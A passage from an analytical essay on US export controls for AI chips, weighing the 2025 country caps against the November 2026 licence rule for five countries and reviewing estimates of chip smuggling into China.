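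These replies justify monitoring sales to countries without a record of smuggling, but not setting a fixed limit for each country. Undetected smuggling is also possible in Tier 1 countries, which BIS did not cap. If officials received reports of large sales to Portugal, they could act when orders rose, without deciding in advance how many chips honest Portuguese buyers might need.

### What lawful buyers would have lost

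The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that India and Luxembourg would have had the same default cap. It also expected that a fixed national allowance would give honest companies reason to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to keep chips from competitors. ITIF gave the example of a country with 25,000 chips left in its allowance and three American suppliers that each want to ship 10,000. Officials would have to choose between the suppliers, though none had done anything wrong.

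The limits on the big cloud companies would have had a similar effect. In *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), published by the Brookings Institution, John Villasenor noted that under the 25 and 7 per cent limits a company could use up most of its Tier 2 allowance in three countries. He expected companies to choose large markets such as India and Brazil, leaving most other Tier 2 countries short of chips. Villasenor did not discuss smuggling, so his article is evidence of the caps' drawbacks but does not show whether the caps were justified overall.

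Hmaidi and Chang worried about the rule's effect on the European Union, which it divided between Tier 1 and Tier 2. A company serving customers in Austria might have built its data centre in Germany to avoid the limits. But they thought the national caps were high enough to make little difference in the short run. The separate allowances for small orders and validated end users would have softened the effect further. The Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that one big cloud company could use up a country's whole cap is therefore overstated, at least for American companies that BIS had approved.

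Most of these critics predicted that buyers would turn to China. ITIF argued that customers could make up for weaker Chinese chips by using more of them, and Microsoft compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G telecommunications. Villasenor thought that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would invest in supply chains outside American control.

Hmaidi and Chang replied that buyers would have no choice until China or someone else could supply high-end chips. The smuggling trade is evidence for this, as Chinese companies were breaking American law to get Nvidia's chips because the domestic ones were worse and scarcer. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. China therefore had few AI chips to export. The critics' prediction is more plausible over a decade, because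 a government planning its data centres that far ahead would have to consider that Washington might tighten the caps and that Chinese chips might improve.

### The tools and whom they act on

Nobody could accuse Grunewald and Fist of playing down the problem. Their median estimate was that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Yet none of their six recommendations was a cap:

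1. Chip companies and distributors should check their customers more thoroughly.
2. BIS should require companies to report large resales and movements of chips.
3. Chip designers should add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China.
4. Intelligence agencies should help BIS map smuggling networks.
5. Congress should reward people who report violations.
6. Congress should increase BIS's budget.

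They published this list in June 2025, a month after BIS had given up on the caps, so leaving caps out does not necessarily mean they opposed them. They also noted that BIS could extend its chip restrictions to third countries that smugglers commonly use.

One of their cases, first reported by the news site The Information, helps show where each tool would apply. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and email address, and rented data centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later, the chips went to China.

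Before a sale, a seller can verify addresses, ask how the buyer will use the chips, forbid resale in the contract and audit its distributors. Some chip companies had already taken such steps to keep their products out of Russia. Grunewald and Fist thought these steps would not be enough for AI chips, because most smuggling probably happens after distributors have sold them. They wanted Nvidia to require the same checks from its distributors and refuse to supply any that did not make them. Because of Nvidia's market share, its terms could cover most of the trade.

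In an end-use check, an official or one of the seller's employees visits the buyer to see whether the chips are where they should be. These checks put pressure on the buyer after delivery, but the Malaysian broker had prepared for one. A visit also shows only where the chips are on that day, so Grunewald and Fist wanted software that could repeat the check remotely.

A duty to report resales would target middlemen. Grunewald and Fist's draft text would require anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items abroad within three months to tell BIS by the end of the following month, giving serial numbers and the new owner's name and address. The seller would not need permission. A smuggler would presumably file nothing or lie, but if the chips later turned up in Shenzhen, investigators would know who had last reported owning them. The threshold leaves some room for evasion, because someone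 could move 100 servers with eight chips each, or 800 chips, without reporting them.

Rewards give insiders a reason to report smuggling. Grunewald and Fist modelled their proposal on the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. They calculated that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, so a warehouse manager who reported one might have received $20 million or more. They wanted foreigners to qualify, since most violations probably happen abroad. They also proposed letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Both ideas depend on collecting money from the violators, and a shell company may have no assets left once it has passed on the chips.

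Penalties work best against established companies with assets in the United States. In 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on the American hard drive maker Seagate for selling to the Chinese company Huawei. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only for wilful violations, but BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about the violation. It has reportedly been reluctant to do so. In December 2024 Senate subcommittee staff urged BIS to charge companies with knowing violations if they ignored strong signs of diversion.

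Putting a company on the Entity List cuts it off from lawful suppliers. That can ruin a real business, such as a distributor that depends on Nvidia, but a smuggler can replace a listed shell company with a new one.

Some of these measures are broad. The duty to report resales would apply to honest owners everywhere, and so would proof of location if BIS made it a condition of export. According to Steptoe, some former officials went further and suggested cutting the licence-free allowance for small orders to perhaps 500 H100s. These proposals would require extra time and paperwork from lawful buyers, but unlike the caps, they would not limit how many chips a buyer who complied could get.

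### The May 2025 decision and the warning signs

BIS's reasons for abandoning the caps in May 2025 closely matched the companies' complaints. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American business and the harm to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not estimate how much smuggling there was or argue that the caps would have failed to reduce it, so the decision is evidence of the new administration's priorities but provides little evidence about whether the caps would have worked.

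Along with the announcement, BIS issued *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists 11 warning signs to help companies avoid supplying smugglers. Some concern the customer's history, such as having bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the first controls began, or a sharp rise in purchases afterwards. Others concern its identity, such as a home address for a large order, a virtual office, almost no presence online, or an address shared with a company under US restrictions. The guidance also tells sellers to be suspicious if they cannot learn where the chips will be installed or where the customer's parent company is based.

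Other warning signs include a freight company listed as the final recipient of servers it has no use for, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space. BIS also told sellers to be wary of cloud companies that would not confirm that their users were based outside China, so the guidance covers remote access as well as smuggling.

BIS recommended seven checks for new customers and cloud companies. Sellers should find out when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, consider whether its business fits the order, and warn it about the licence rules. They should get a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what, and written confirmation from the data centre that it can run them, preferably backed by a visit or an independent audit. BIS also advised extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

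The guidance made it harder for sellers to claim they did not know about a violation, though it added no licence requirement. Sellers may not proceed with a transaction if they know a violation is about to occur, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training AI models that might support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the companies had broken no rule.

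Many honest companies would show some of these signs. The AI boom began after October 2022, so a firm with no earlier purchases is often a legitimate new business. A careful smuggler can avoid several of the signs, as the Malaysian broker did by providing a website and space in a data centre. A buyer that one distributor turns away can also try another. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, its larger orders would have gone to a single licensing office, which could have noticed that the same company kept applying.

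## The argument for licensing only the suspected transit countries

One office can license chip exports without a worldwide rule. BIS could review every order from Malaysia, where investigators suspect smuggling, and let companies in Portugal buy freely. Supporters of this middle position accept both that someone should review a sale before the chips leave and that most of the 120 or so capped countries had no known part in smuggling.

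BIS had done something similar in October 2023 for much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and again in November 2026 for five more countries.

### Licences, caps and blacklists

Under a country-based licence requirement, the seller must apply before shipping to anyone in the named country. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it, or attach conditions such as a later inspection. There is no fixed total, so they could refuse even the first H100 or approve more than the 50,000 that the default cap would have allowed.

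Suppose three Malaysian buyers want H100s. A university wants 64, a local cloud company wants 60,000, and a newly registered trading firm wants 2,000 that it plans to send to Shenzhen.

Under the caps, the university could have bought its chips without a licence. The cloud company's order would have exceeded the country's default allowance, so the company would have had to become a validated end user or wait for its government to negotiate a higher limit. The trading firm would have needed a licence and might have got one.

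A country-based licence requirement makes all three apply. Officials could approve the university and the cloud company and turn down the trading firm, if they realised its story was false. If BIS relied on the Entity List instead, nobody would have to apply until BIS had identified the trading firm, and by then the chips might be in China.

| | Country cap (January 2025 rule) | Country licence (November 2026 rule) | Entity List |
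|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Unvetted buyers in about 120 countries | All buyers in five more countries, except American-owned ones | Named companies and people |
| Limit on quantity | About 50,000 H100s per country by default, 2025–2027 | No fixed limit | Usually no chips at all |
| When officials can stop a sale | Before larger orders ship | Before any order ships | Once they have identified the company |
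| How a smuggler might get round it | Small orders, or a false story while the allowance lasts | A false story, or a buyer in another country | A new company |

The licence depends heavily on the official's judgement. If the trading firm lies convincingly, nothing limits how many chips it can order, which is why the defenders wanted a cap as well.

### The 2025 draft for Malaysia and Thailand

The government came close to this policy in the summer of 2025. In July, two months after BIS gave up on the caps, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through intermediaries there. Officials planned to repeal the caps at the same time. For the first few months, companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping to both places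 without a licence. The draft also included exceptions to protect chip manufacturing, because many semiconductor companies package their products in Southeast Asia.

BIS never issued the draft, which became public in July 2025. That month, Malaysia introduced its own permits for American AI chips leaving the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). But BIS did not enforce a licence requirement on ordinary sales to Malaysia until November 2026, sixteen months later.

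That delay is a problem for the middle position. Its supporters can argue that if smugglers move to other countries, officials can add those countries as the smugglers arrive. But officials took well over a year here, even though they already suspected two countries and had a draft rule.

### The five countries in the November 2026 rule

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that requires sellers to get a licence to export or reexport AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and owners to get one to transfer chips within those countries. BIS wrote that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and in its more detailed outline called the risk "unacceptable".

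As Morrison Foerster explained, the rule also restored the older licence requirements for the arms-embargoed countries and for the groups that BIS added in 2023. Along with the five countries, Vietnam and much of the Middle East therefore need licences.

The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS can also act quickly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the agency made this rule under a 2018 export control law without the usual advance notice. The rule is already in force, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

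Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new country licences if the sender of the chips reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply for one. The January 2025 rule would have let Microsoft place no more than 7 per cent of its computing power in Malaysia.

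For the large cloud companies, the exclusion makes some sense as a measure against smuggling. But someone who can register a shell company in Kuala Lumpur might also try to pass one off as American. BIS would then depend on the sender's report and on how carefully the sender had checked who controlled the buyer.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned governments that the Commerce Department would monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider consequences. These include restrictions on imports from the country, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing under US export rules. The department could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

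This warning applies to every country. It replaces the larger allowance that governments could get under the caps by giving assurances. It could also hurt people with no connection to AI, such as Malaysian furniture makers if an import restriction fell on them.

### Chips that stay in the country

The rule is named after a separate control on remote access. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

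Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two connected sites. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

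The control also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thought some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A Chinese social media company can therefore keep using rented chips to pick videos for its users. To train a large AI model on the same chips, it would need a host with a licence.

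This control depends on who the customer is, so it covers a data centre with a large Chinese tenant whether the data centre is in Switzerland or Malaysia. It would do so even if BIS had named no countries. The country licences mainly help prevent chips from being physically removed.

The rule also removed the caps and the worldwide licence requirement behind them. A Polish company without a Chinese parent can therefore buy AI chips without a licence, unless the seller knows that the chips will go to a restricted user or into a data centre covered by the remote-access control.

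### Whether the list matches the evidence

The case for licensing only suspected countries depends on having good reasons to suspect them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, pointed out that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence. Nor, according to the article, does it establish how much diversion the licences could stop that better enforcement of the existing rules could not. The official press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the five countries at all. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that the government now uses for AI, under an executive order.)

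Outside research supports part of BIS's list. Grunewald and Fist named Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia as diversion routes. They did not name Thailand, which appeared in the government's own draft a month later. BIS left out the other two places they named, Japan and Taiwan. Both are close American partners with their own export controls, which may be a good reason to leave enforcement to them, but their omission means that BIS did not choose countries on suspicion alone.

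BIS's next step offers some support for including all four Southeast Asian countries. Less than a week after the rule took effect, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reported that three of the seven were in Singapore, two in Malaysia, one in Thailand and one in Indonesia. The United States had listed the Indonesian firm under Malaysia, and the Malaysian trade ministry corrected the mistake.

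Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). If the suspicions are right, the group could have avoided a licence requirement for Singapore alone by buying through its subsidiaries in three other countries. Advocates of targeted enforcement can instead argue that BIS should have acted sooner against this one group of companies and spared all four countries a licence requirement.

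In 2025, US officials drafted a rule to restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand because they suspected that smugglers were sending chips through both countries to China. Supporters of this approach can argue that licensing exports only to suspected transit countries would address known smuggling routes without limiting sales to the rest of the world.

Brazil is much harder to explain. None of the seven companies is Brazilian, and Brazil was neither in the 2025 draft nor among the places Grunewald and Fist named. The government may have intelligence it has not published. It may also be acting in advance because it expects smugglers who can no longer buy easily in Southeast Asia to look for another large market where big orders seem normal.

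That theory would equally justify requiring licences for India, which is not on the list. It also gives up the main attraction of the middle position, that countries face restrictions because of evidence about what has happened there. The public evidence makes the four Southeast Asian countries a reasonable choice, but Brazil's inclusion has to be taken on trust.

The lack of published reasons also makes it harder for a government to get its country taken off the list, because the remedy depends on what put it there. The government could hire inspectors if customs checks were weak, or close down a company if that company was responsible. Malaysia was still asking Washington to clarify the restrictions two days after the announcement, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

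### Lawful buyers in a licensed country

For small buyers in the five countries, the November rule is stricter than the caps would have been. The exemption for small orders disappeared with the caps, so the university that wants 64 chips now has to wait for an official's decision. Ending the exemption closes a large gap that the caps would have left for smugglers, but most of the buyers who now have to apply are honest.

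Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that certain designs are controlled AI processors unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs a licence, so a Singaporean company designing a chip for some other purpose may also find it harder to get the chip made.

Large local buyers are better off than under the caps, at least in principle. The cloud company that wants 60,000 H100s can apply for all of them, and other companies' purchases do not reduce its chance of approval. But it has no cap to plan around. BIS would have presumed approval for applications below the cap. In its outline of the November rule, BIS promised case-by-case review for remote-access licences but described no review policy for the five countries.

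Most of the burden will be paperwork if BIS approves ordinary buyers within a few weeks, but if approval takes months, a Malaysian cloud company could lose customers to an American competitor that needs no licence. BIS could reduce that risk by approving reliable local operators in advance, as it began doing for data centres in October 2024. It could also exempt very small orders again, with a limit well below 1,700 chips.

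A country-wide licence requirement still covers more companies than the evidence implicates, but it also provides a check on companies that nobody has heard of yet. That makes it reasonable for countries where shell companies have repeatedly bought chips for China, but hard to justify for countries with no known cases.

### How governments and companies responded

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but did not discuss the choice of countries. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that some lawmakers wanted to go further and were trying to add more export controls to the annual defence bill.

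The Southeast Asian governments responded cautiously. Ang quoted Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, as saying that Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending American chips to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws.

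Four days before BIS released the rule for public inspection, Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies, Teoh reported. The United States will have trouble showing that a government tolerates evasion if that government asked for evidence and did not get it.

Malaysia at first stressed that it would cooperate. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the Entity List decision, the government told operators not to rent space or provide services to the seven companies. Action against named firms was enough to prompt this step, without a country-wide licence.

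Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that by 6 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was calling the restrictions "quite worrying" and warning that they could affect tens of thousands of workers. He had asked two ministers to find out from chipmakers what the effects would be. He said Malaysia was negotiating and had begun working with Singapore on a joint approach and with other members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, on a common position. Washington now has to manage a regional trade dispute that it might have avoided by listing only the seven companies.

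Companies were less sure what to expect. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, told reporters that "it's still an interim rule". In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for clearer guidance and for help with the licensing requirements.

### Malaysian data centres and their lenders

Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. It approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. That was more than a third of all the investment it approved. By November, 55 of its 117 approved data centre projects were operating. Industry sources cited by Teoh estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market.

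Bankers told Teoh that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centres and expected delays of up to six months. But Teoh's article appeared on 13 November, three days before the rule became public. Lenders were reacting to the Megaspeed affair and to controls they expected, so the pause does not show the effect of the country licences.

One investment banker feared that imported processors would not arrive, leaving a data centre with nothing to offer, and warned that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". Action against individual companies can therefore frighten lenders too, although an operator with clean records has less to fear from an investigation than from a licence requirement that covers everyone.

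After the rule came out, Mustaffa found that investors were more selective but were not leaving. Samuel Tan, who heads a property consultancy, expected projects to have trouble getting funding if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. The former manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients.

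Most of these fears concern Chinese tenants, so they have more to do with the remote-access control than with the country licences. A data centre in Poland with the same tenants would have the same problem. The country licence adds a different risk, that a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers will be unable to get chips. BIS has handled applications for only a few weeks, too little time to tell how serious that risk is. Meanwhile, lenders can avoid it by favouring American-owned projects, which do not need the licence.

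## How much diversion there was and what was known in January 2025

When BIS issued the caps, the public evidence on chip smuggling consisted mainly of two forecasts from 2023 and a series of press investigations from 2024. Estimates of the total came later, and they are large. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters of those arrived in 2025, so that share cannot have been a reason for a rule issued that January. Officials may still have been right to worry about large-scale smuggling before anyone could show how large it was.

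### Forecasts from 2023

In October 2023, a year after the first controls, two papers estimated how many chips smugglers could get into China. Erich Grunewald co-wrote both, so they were not independent.

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated that about 5,500 advanced chips could be smuggled into China in 2025. They assumed that people linked to the Chinese state would try to smuggle on a large scale and that the United States would take no new steps to stop them. Their range ran from 150 chips to 200,000, and they gave about a one in five chance of more than 25,000.

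Grunewald and Aird considered two smuggling methods. Shell companies in several countries could each place small orders with distributors, which might yield 1,500 chips in 2025. Alternatively, a few working cloud companies could act as fronts, buying in bulk from Nvidia or server makers and sending most of the chips on to China, which might yield 14,000. Smuggling costs would reduce the computing power a buyer got for each dollar by about 3 per cent with cloud companies, compared with 20 per cent with shell companies.

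CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which Grunewald wrote with Tim Fist, projected that thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year would be smuggled if smugglers made a serious effort. It gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 would be smuggled in 2024. Both papers estimated that the trade was still small in 2023, probably hundreds of chips and at most a few thousand.

The CNAS paper called for holding smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, because developing a leading AI model at the time took thousands or tens of thousands. By that standard, even the low end of its forecast was a serious failure of the controls. An official who read these papers had good reason to expect serious smuggling, although neither paper had found it on that scale.

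### What reporters counted in 2024

The first press reports, in 2023, described sales of a few dozen chips at a time. Most were A100s, an older Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could have stockpiled before the controls began. H100s are better evidence of smuggling because sellers already needed a licence to send them to China when Nvidia launched them in March 2023.

In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online. Its reporters contacted 25 of them, and many sellers had dozens of chips available each month. In August, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000, worth $103 million.

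The Information published its investigation eight days after The New York Times. It had interviewed eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and some authorised distributors, and had reviewed procurement documents. The report of the Malaysian broker's order for 2,400 H100s came from this investigation. Grunewald and Fist also list a reported sale of 4,800 chips.

Those three large deals add up to 9,200 chips. The founder of a Chinese start-up estimated in a Financial Times article that September that China had more than 100,000 H100s, but no reporter had counted anything close to that many.

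The investigations were good evidence that Chinese companies could buy restricted chips without much trouble, and that some sales were far too large for travellers to have carried the chips in suitcases. They were weaker evidence of how many chips were smuggled in total. Much of the information came from sellers, who have reason to exaggerate what they can supply, and several shops might have been offering the same chips. But a broker with a few rich customers has no need to advertise, so reporters could easily have missed the biggest deals.

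Grunewald and Fist also estimated the size of the market by searching three Chinese websites, where they found 57 listings for servers with H100s or H200s and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, those offering servers reported an average of about 1,200 chips and those offering individual chips about 400. If every listing had matched these averages, the total stock in December 2024 would have been about 98,000 chips. Some listings were probably fake, and Grunewald and Fist called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". They published the result only in June 2025, but BIS staff who read Chinese could have run the same search.

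Prices are a rough guide to how plentiful smuggled chips were. Grunewald and Fist read the press reports as showing that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which would suggest a plentiful supply. But the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case cost $50,000 each, including servers, and Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so buyers often paid heavily for the chips they could get.

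### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In June 2025, five months after BIS issued the caps, Grunewald and Fist published an estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, not a count. They set a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of sellers, and had a computer pick a value from each range and calculate the total, many times over. Their estimate is the median, or middle value, of those totals.

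The simulation covered the same two methods as the 2023 forecasts. For shell companies, it used between 38 and 150 vendors in China, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. A middling draw, such as 75 vendors each selling 130 chips a month, comes to 117,000 chips a year. The yearly total ranges from under 8,000 with the lowest values to 1.8 million with the highest.

To estimate diversion through cloud companies acting as fronts, Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. Three such companies that each bought 30,000 chips and diverted two-thirds would add 60,000 diverted chips a year. Grunewald and Fist thought it 75 per cent likely that only the shell-company method was in large-scale use in 2024, and 20 per cent likely that both methods were. They gave a 5 per cent chance that their whole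 approach was wrong.

The weakest input is the number of chips each vendor sold. The study's tally of press reports gave an average of about 200 a year, the bottom of the range it used. At that rate, seventy vendors would have sold 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. The range extends higher because reporters had found single deals involving thousands of chips. This is reasonable, since one big dealer can outsell dozens of small ones, but the estimate then depends on how many big dealers there were, and the press had found only a few.

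Published versions of the estimate's range differ. Grunewald and Fist wrote that the total could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI, comparing the study with its own, gives a 90 per cent range of 17,000 to 772,000 in a table, with a median of 136,000, and rounds the range to 20,000 to 800,000 in its text. The original wording seems to be a looser description of the same range. In every version, the range includes both a modest black market and one several times larger than the study's median.

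### Counting at both ends of the trade

Epoch AI had more evidence by April 2026. It reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave lawful channels and then reach a buyer in China, so estimates of how many chips leave and how many arrive should roughly agree. Because smuggled chips vary widely in power, it stated its results in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. It counted a B200 as about two and a half H100s and an A100 as a little under a third of one.

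Epoch AI listed allegations of chip diversion from indictments and press reports in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Servers built by the American company Supermicro and chips bought by Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, made up almost 90 per cent of that computing power. Neither set of allegations was public in January 2025.

Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumed, for instance, that at least half of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and that the number of diverted Megaspeed chips was between zero and 50,000. It then scaled the total up to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

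At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as Grunewald and Fist had done. It used Grunewald and Fist's vendor figures for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 vendors for 2025, when reporters had published fewer counts. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through dealers whom reporters could in principle find, and raised the total to cover the rest. This gave a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

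The published estimate averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the supply-side one. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

Smuggled chips would make up about 35 per cent of China's total supply if 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. This assumes a lawful supply of about 1.2 million, which is implied by Epoch AI's statement that the alleged smuggling on its list, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equalled about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. The smuggled share is about 19 per cent at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 57 per cent at the top.

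The share also depends on what counts as China's computing power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. It put smuggled chips at 452,000, or about a sixth of that total. Grunewald and Fist had given a median estimate of 10 per cent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired in 2024, but their total included many processors that Huawei could assemble from parts TSMC had already made.

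Epoch AI's separate figure for 2024 is more relevant to the decision to impose caps. The group estimated that smugglers brought 169,000 chips into China that year, with the computing power of 159,000 H100s (range 64,000 to 419,000). That central estimate is about three times what the default cap would have allowed a whole country over three years. For 2025, the estimate rose to 280,000 chips, but their computing power tripled to 480,000 H100-equivalents because so many were B200s or similar chips.

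### How much smuggling goes unseen

The estimate at the supply end depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. To find the total, divide the known amount by that share. Suppose that a little over half of what is on Epoch AI's list, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, really reached China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 187,500 |
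| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

The same evidence can therefore support totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25 per cent, influenced by research suggesting that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It argued that detection should be easier for chips than for drugs, because catching a regular smuggler can reveal years of earlier deals. This argument is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The difference affects only the low totals, and at 60 per cent the total in the example is 250,000.

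In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, which is why Epoch AI included Megaspeed on its list. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents should come off the list.

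But in November 2026, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* linked a former Megaspeed executive to shipments of at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Grunewald notes that the Chinese companies involved reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than are on Epoch AI's entire list. The account comes from two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed had bought. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If even half of the reported chips reached China, an estimate in the hundreds of thousands is hard to dismiss as exaggerated.

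### How far the estimates support one another

Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 was 136,000 chips, and Epoch AI's was 169,000. The closeness of these figures is only weak evidence that either is right, because both relied on the same few press investigations. Grunewald and Fist's CNAS model based its number of vendors on the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 distributors, and Epoch AI used the same number to estimate sales in China. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS result forward. All three estimates are therefore too high if many of those distributors had no chips to sell, or too low if reporters missed a large private trade.

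Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is probably too narrow, because the two estimates it averages share sources. Averaging narrows the range because an error in one estimate may cancel an error in the other, but errors are less likely to cancel when both estimates could be wrong for the same reason.

The strongest separate evidence is the indictment in the Supermicro case. According to Epoch AI, it alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone, which would be more than four times the value of the deal The Information had described a year earlier. No court has yet ruled on that claim, but prosecutors can obtain company records that reporters usually cannot.

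*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), a Financial Times investigation, drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. It found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. Epoch AI converts that to about 24,000 chips, though some may also appear in the Supermicro indictment.

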